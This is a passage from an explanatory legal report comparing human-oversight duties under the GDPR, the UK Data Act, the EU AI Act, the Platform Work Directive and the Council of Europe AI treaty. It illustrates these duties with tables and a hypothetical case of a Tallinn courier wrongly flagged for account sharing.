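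Earlier that year, a Dutch appeal court had similarly found that Uber's staff played little more than a symbolic role in deactivating several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate Digital Omnibus on data law. The new wording would have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. That would have helped a platform argue that automatic suspensions are "necessary". A draft compromise among EU governments appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

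EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations produce a new law.

The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, changed the test in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act also now permits most such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, including human intervention on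 request. It keeps tighter limits for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

The British wording makes it harder to present a click as a decision, but a manager can't tell from it whether two minutes per file counts as meaningful.

These rights differ from the oversight duty in the AI Act in almost every respect.

| | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 | UK rules |
|---|---|---|---|
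| Trigger | The system is high-risk, whether or not a person makes the decision | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision with such effects and no meaningful human involvement |
| Who can claim it | No individual; authorities enforce the duty | The person affected | The person affected |
| Who must act | The developer, with staffing left to the deployer under Article 26 | The organisation that makes the decision | The organisation that makes the decision |
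| Timing | Design before sale, oversight throughout use | A limit on deciding at all, then intervention on request | Mainly after the decision |

If a caseworker really decides whether to suspend a payment, the decision is not solely automated, so the claimant has no right under Article 22 to human intervention afterwards. An organisation can therefore choose whether to involve a person before or after the decision. A check beforehand prevents more harm, but a later review lets the claimant add facts that the file lacks. Lawmakers who want people to have both protections must require both, as they did for platform workers.

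### What the Council of Europe treaty adds inside the EU

The Framework Convention largely gives way to EU law within the EU. Article 27(2) of the treaty, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), provides that EU members that are parties apply EU rules "in their mutual relations". International lawyers call this a disconnection clause. If France and Germany were both bound by the treaty and disagreed about the oversight of German software in a French hospital, they would apply the AI Act rather than the treaty.

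Under the clause, EU members must still respect the treaty's object and purpose, and the treaty still applies in full between them and other parties. According to the Council of Europe, the clause also covers non-EU countries that take part in the internal market, but only to the extent that EU rules bind them.

For now the clause displaces little, because the EU has joined the treaty and none of its member states has joined separately. However, agreements that the EU concludes bind its member states under EU law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) recommended signing the treaty and called for implementing it in the EU exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. According to the proposal, the treaty mainly added geographic reach.

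That reach could matter to a benefit claimant in Ukraine, where the AI Act doesn't apply. If Ukraine ratifies, it will have to give people effective safeguards against AI systems that significantly affect their rights.

Inside the EU, the treaty has three smaller uses:

- The EU must report to the other parties within two years of becoming bound, so a British or Swiss delegate could ask why it postponed its oversight duties.
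- EU courts interpret EU laws consistently with the EU's treaties where the wording allows. A claimant's lawyer could therefore cite the treaty's requirement of "effective" safeguards when arguing about what "commensurate" oversight means.
- The treaty covers any use of AI by a public authority that could interfere with human rights, while Article 14 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems. A harmful public use missing from the Act's list would still need attention.

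None of this lowers protection, because Article 22 of the treaty lets each party go further than the treaty requires.

### A courier in Tallinn

Suppose that in January 2028 a delivery platform in Estonia, which has already written the Platform Work Directive into national law, starts using new software to detect shared accounts. On a Friday evening the software flags a courier's account because it shows two deliveries eight kilometres apart completed within four minutes. It classifies the account as shared by two people and recommends a suspension. In fact the courier's phone had lost its signal, so the app recorded the first delivery 25 minutes late.

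The software is probably high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III includes systems that monitor workers' behaviour or help decide whether to end their contracts. The platform built the software and uses it, so the platform is both developer and deployer.

| Duty | Who performs it | When | Can one reviewer do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in ways to understand, override and stop the system (AI Act, Article 14) | The platform's engineers | Before launch | No |
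| Assign a competent overseer and monitor the system (AI Act, Article 26) | Managers and overseers | Throughout use | Partly |
| Have a human being decide on the suspension (Directive, Article 10) | The reviewer | Before it takes effect | Yes |
| Give written reasons (Directive, Article 11) | The reviewer, for the platform | By the day it takes effect | Yes |
| Explain the decision and discuss it (Directive, Article 11) | A contact person with competence, training and authority | After the courier asks | Yes |
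| Review the decision (Directive, Article 11) | The platform | Within two weeks of the request | Possibly, but a colleague is better |
| Provide human intervention (GDPR, Article 22) | The platform | Normally within a month of the request | Yes, if the duty applies |
| Evaluate the system's effects with workers' representatives (Directive, Article 10) | The platform | At least every two years | No |

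Under the directive, a reviewer has to decide first, and a good one would compare the delivery time with the app's upload time. If she notices the 25-minute delay, the courier keeps working and nobody needs the later procedures.

If she misses it but has genuinely considered the case, the platform has still met the directive's requirement that a person decide, and Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't apply. If she clicked without considering the case, the platform has probably breached the directive, and the courier can also argue that the decision was solely automated. If another company had supplied the fraud score and the platform always followed it, that company could have its own duties under the *SCHUFA* ruling.

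Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide that right. Since the directive entitles the courier to an explanation, the platform should not have to write a second one under the AI Act.

One well-placed reviewer could therefore handle most of the duties that concern individual decisions. If the software recommends 30 suspensions a day and each takes ten minutes to check, she needs five hours. Four requests for review at half an hour each take two more hours, so the work fits into one working day.

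But she would be reviewing her own decisions, and if she doesn't know about late uploads, she would probably repeat the mistake. Two part-time reviewers who exchange files would need about the same total hours. The platform also needs someone to look for patterns across cases, such as fifty late uploads caused by a faulty app update. No reviewer can spot a late upload if the screen hides the upload time.

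### Three dangers of overlap

Duplicate paperwork takes time away from oversight. If the reviewer has to enter the same reasons in two extra forms, at three minutes per form, she spends three hours a day on them for 30 recommendations, compared with five hours reading the files. The platform could avoid this by keeping one record of what she saw, what she decided, why, and when the decision took effect. Authorities can also help. The amended AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to cooperate with bodies that protect fundamental rights and to exchange information where necessary, but it does not require all of them to accept the same form.

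Gaps are more harmful because the people affected can't easily see them. The EU has promised to apply the treaty to private firms through the AI Act, but this depends partly on high-risk duties that don't start until December 2027. If enough states ratify the treaty for it to take effect that spring, those duties won't yet apply. The GDPR and other laws would cover some cases in the meantime, but they don't replace Article 14 of the AI Act.

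A company can also create a gap in oversight by describing the same employee's role differently to different authorities. It might tell the data protection authority that a person makes every decision, so Article 22 doesn't apply, and tell the AI authority that light checking is enough because people can ask for a review. Each statement sounds reasonable by itself, but an inspector who saw both would ask how long the employee spends on a file and who conducts the reviews.

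Legislators can reduce such gaps by letting one duty replace another only to the extent that the replacement applies. The new power to limit the AI Act's requirements for medical devices has such a condition, but the change for machinery took effect before the replacement duty existed.

Conflicting time limits are sometimes easy to handle. The GDPR normally allows a month to respond to a request and the Platform Work Directive allows two weeks, so a platform can comply with both by answering within two weeks. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, while the GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. The Act deals with this conflict by letting data protection law set a different period.

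Following the strictest rule doesn't work when one law calls for more information and another forbids collecting it. The courier may have complained about the lost signal in a private chat with another courier, and reading that chat would help the reviewer decide correctly. But the directive prohibits platforms from processing data about private conversations. The reviewer can call the courier and ask what happened, if the platform gives her time.
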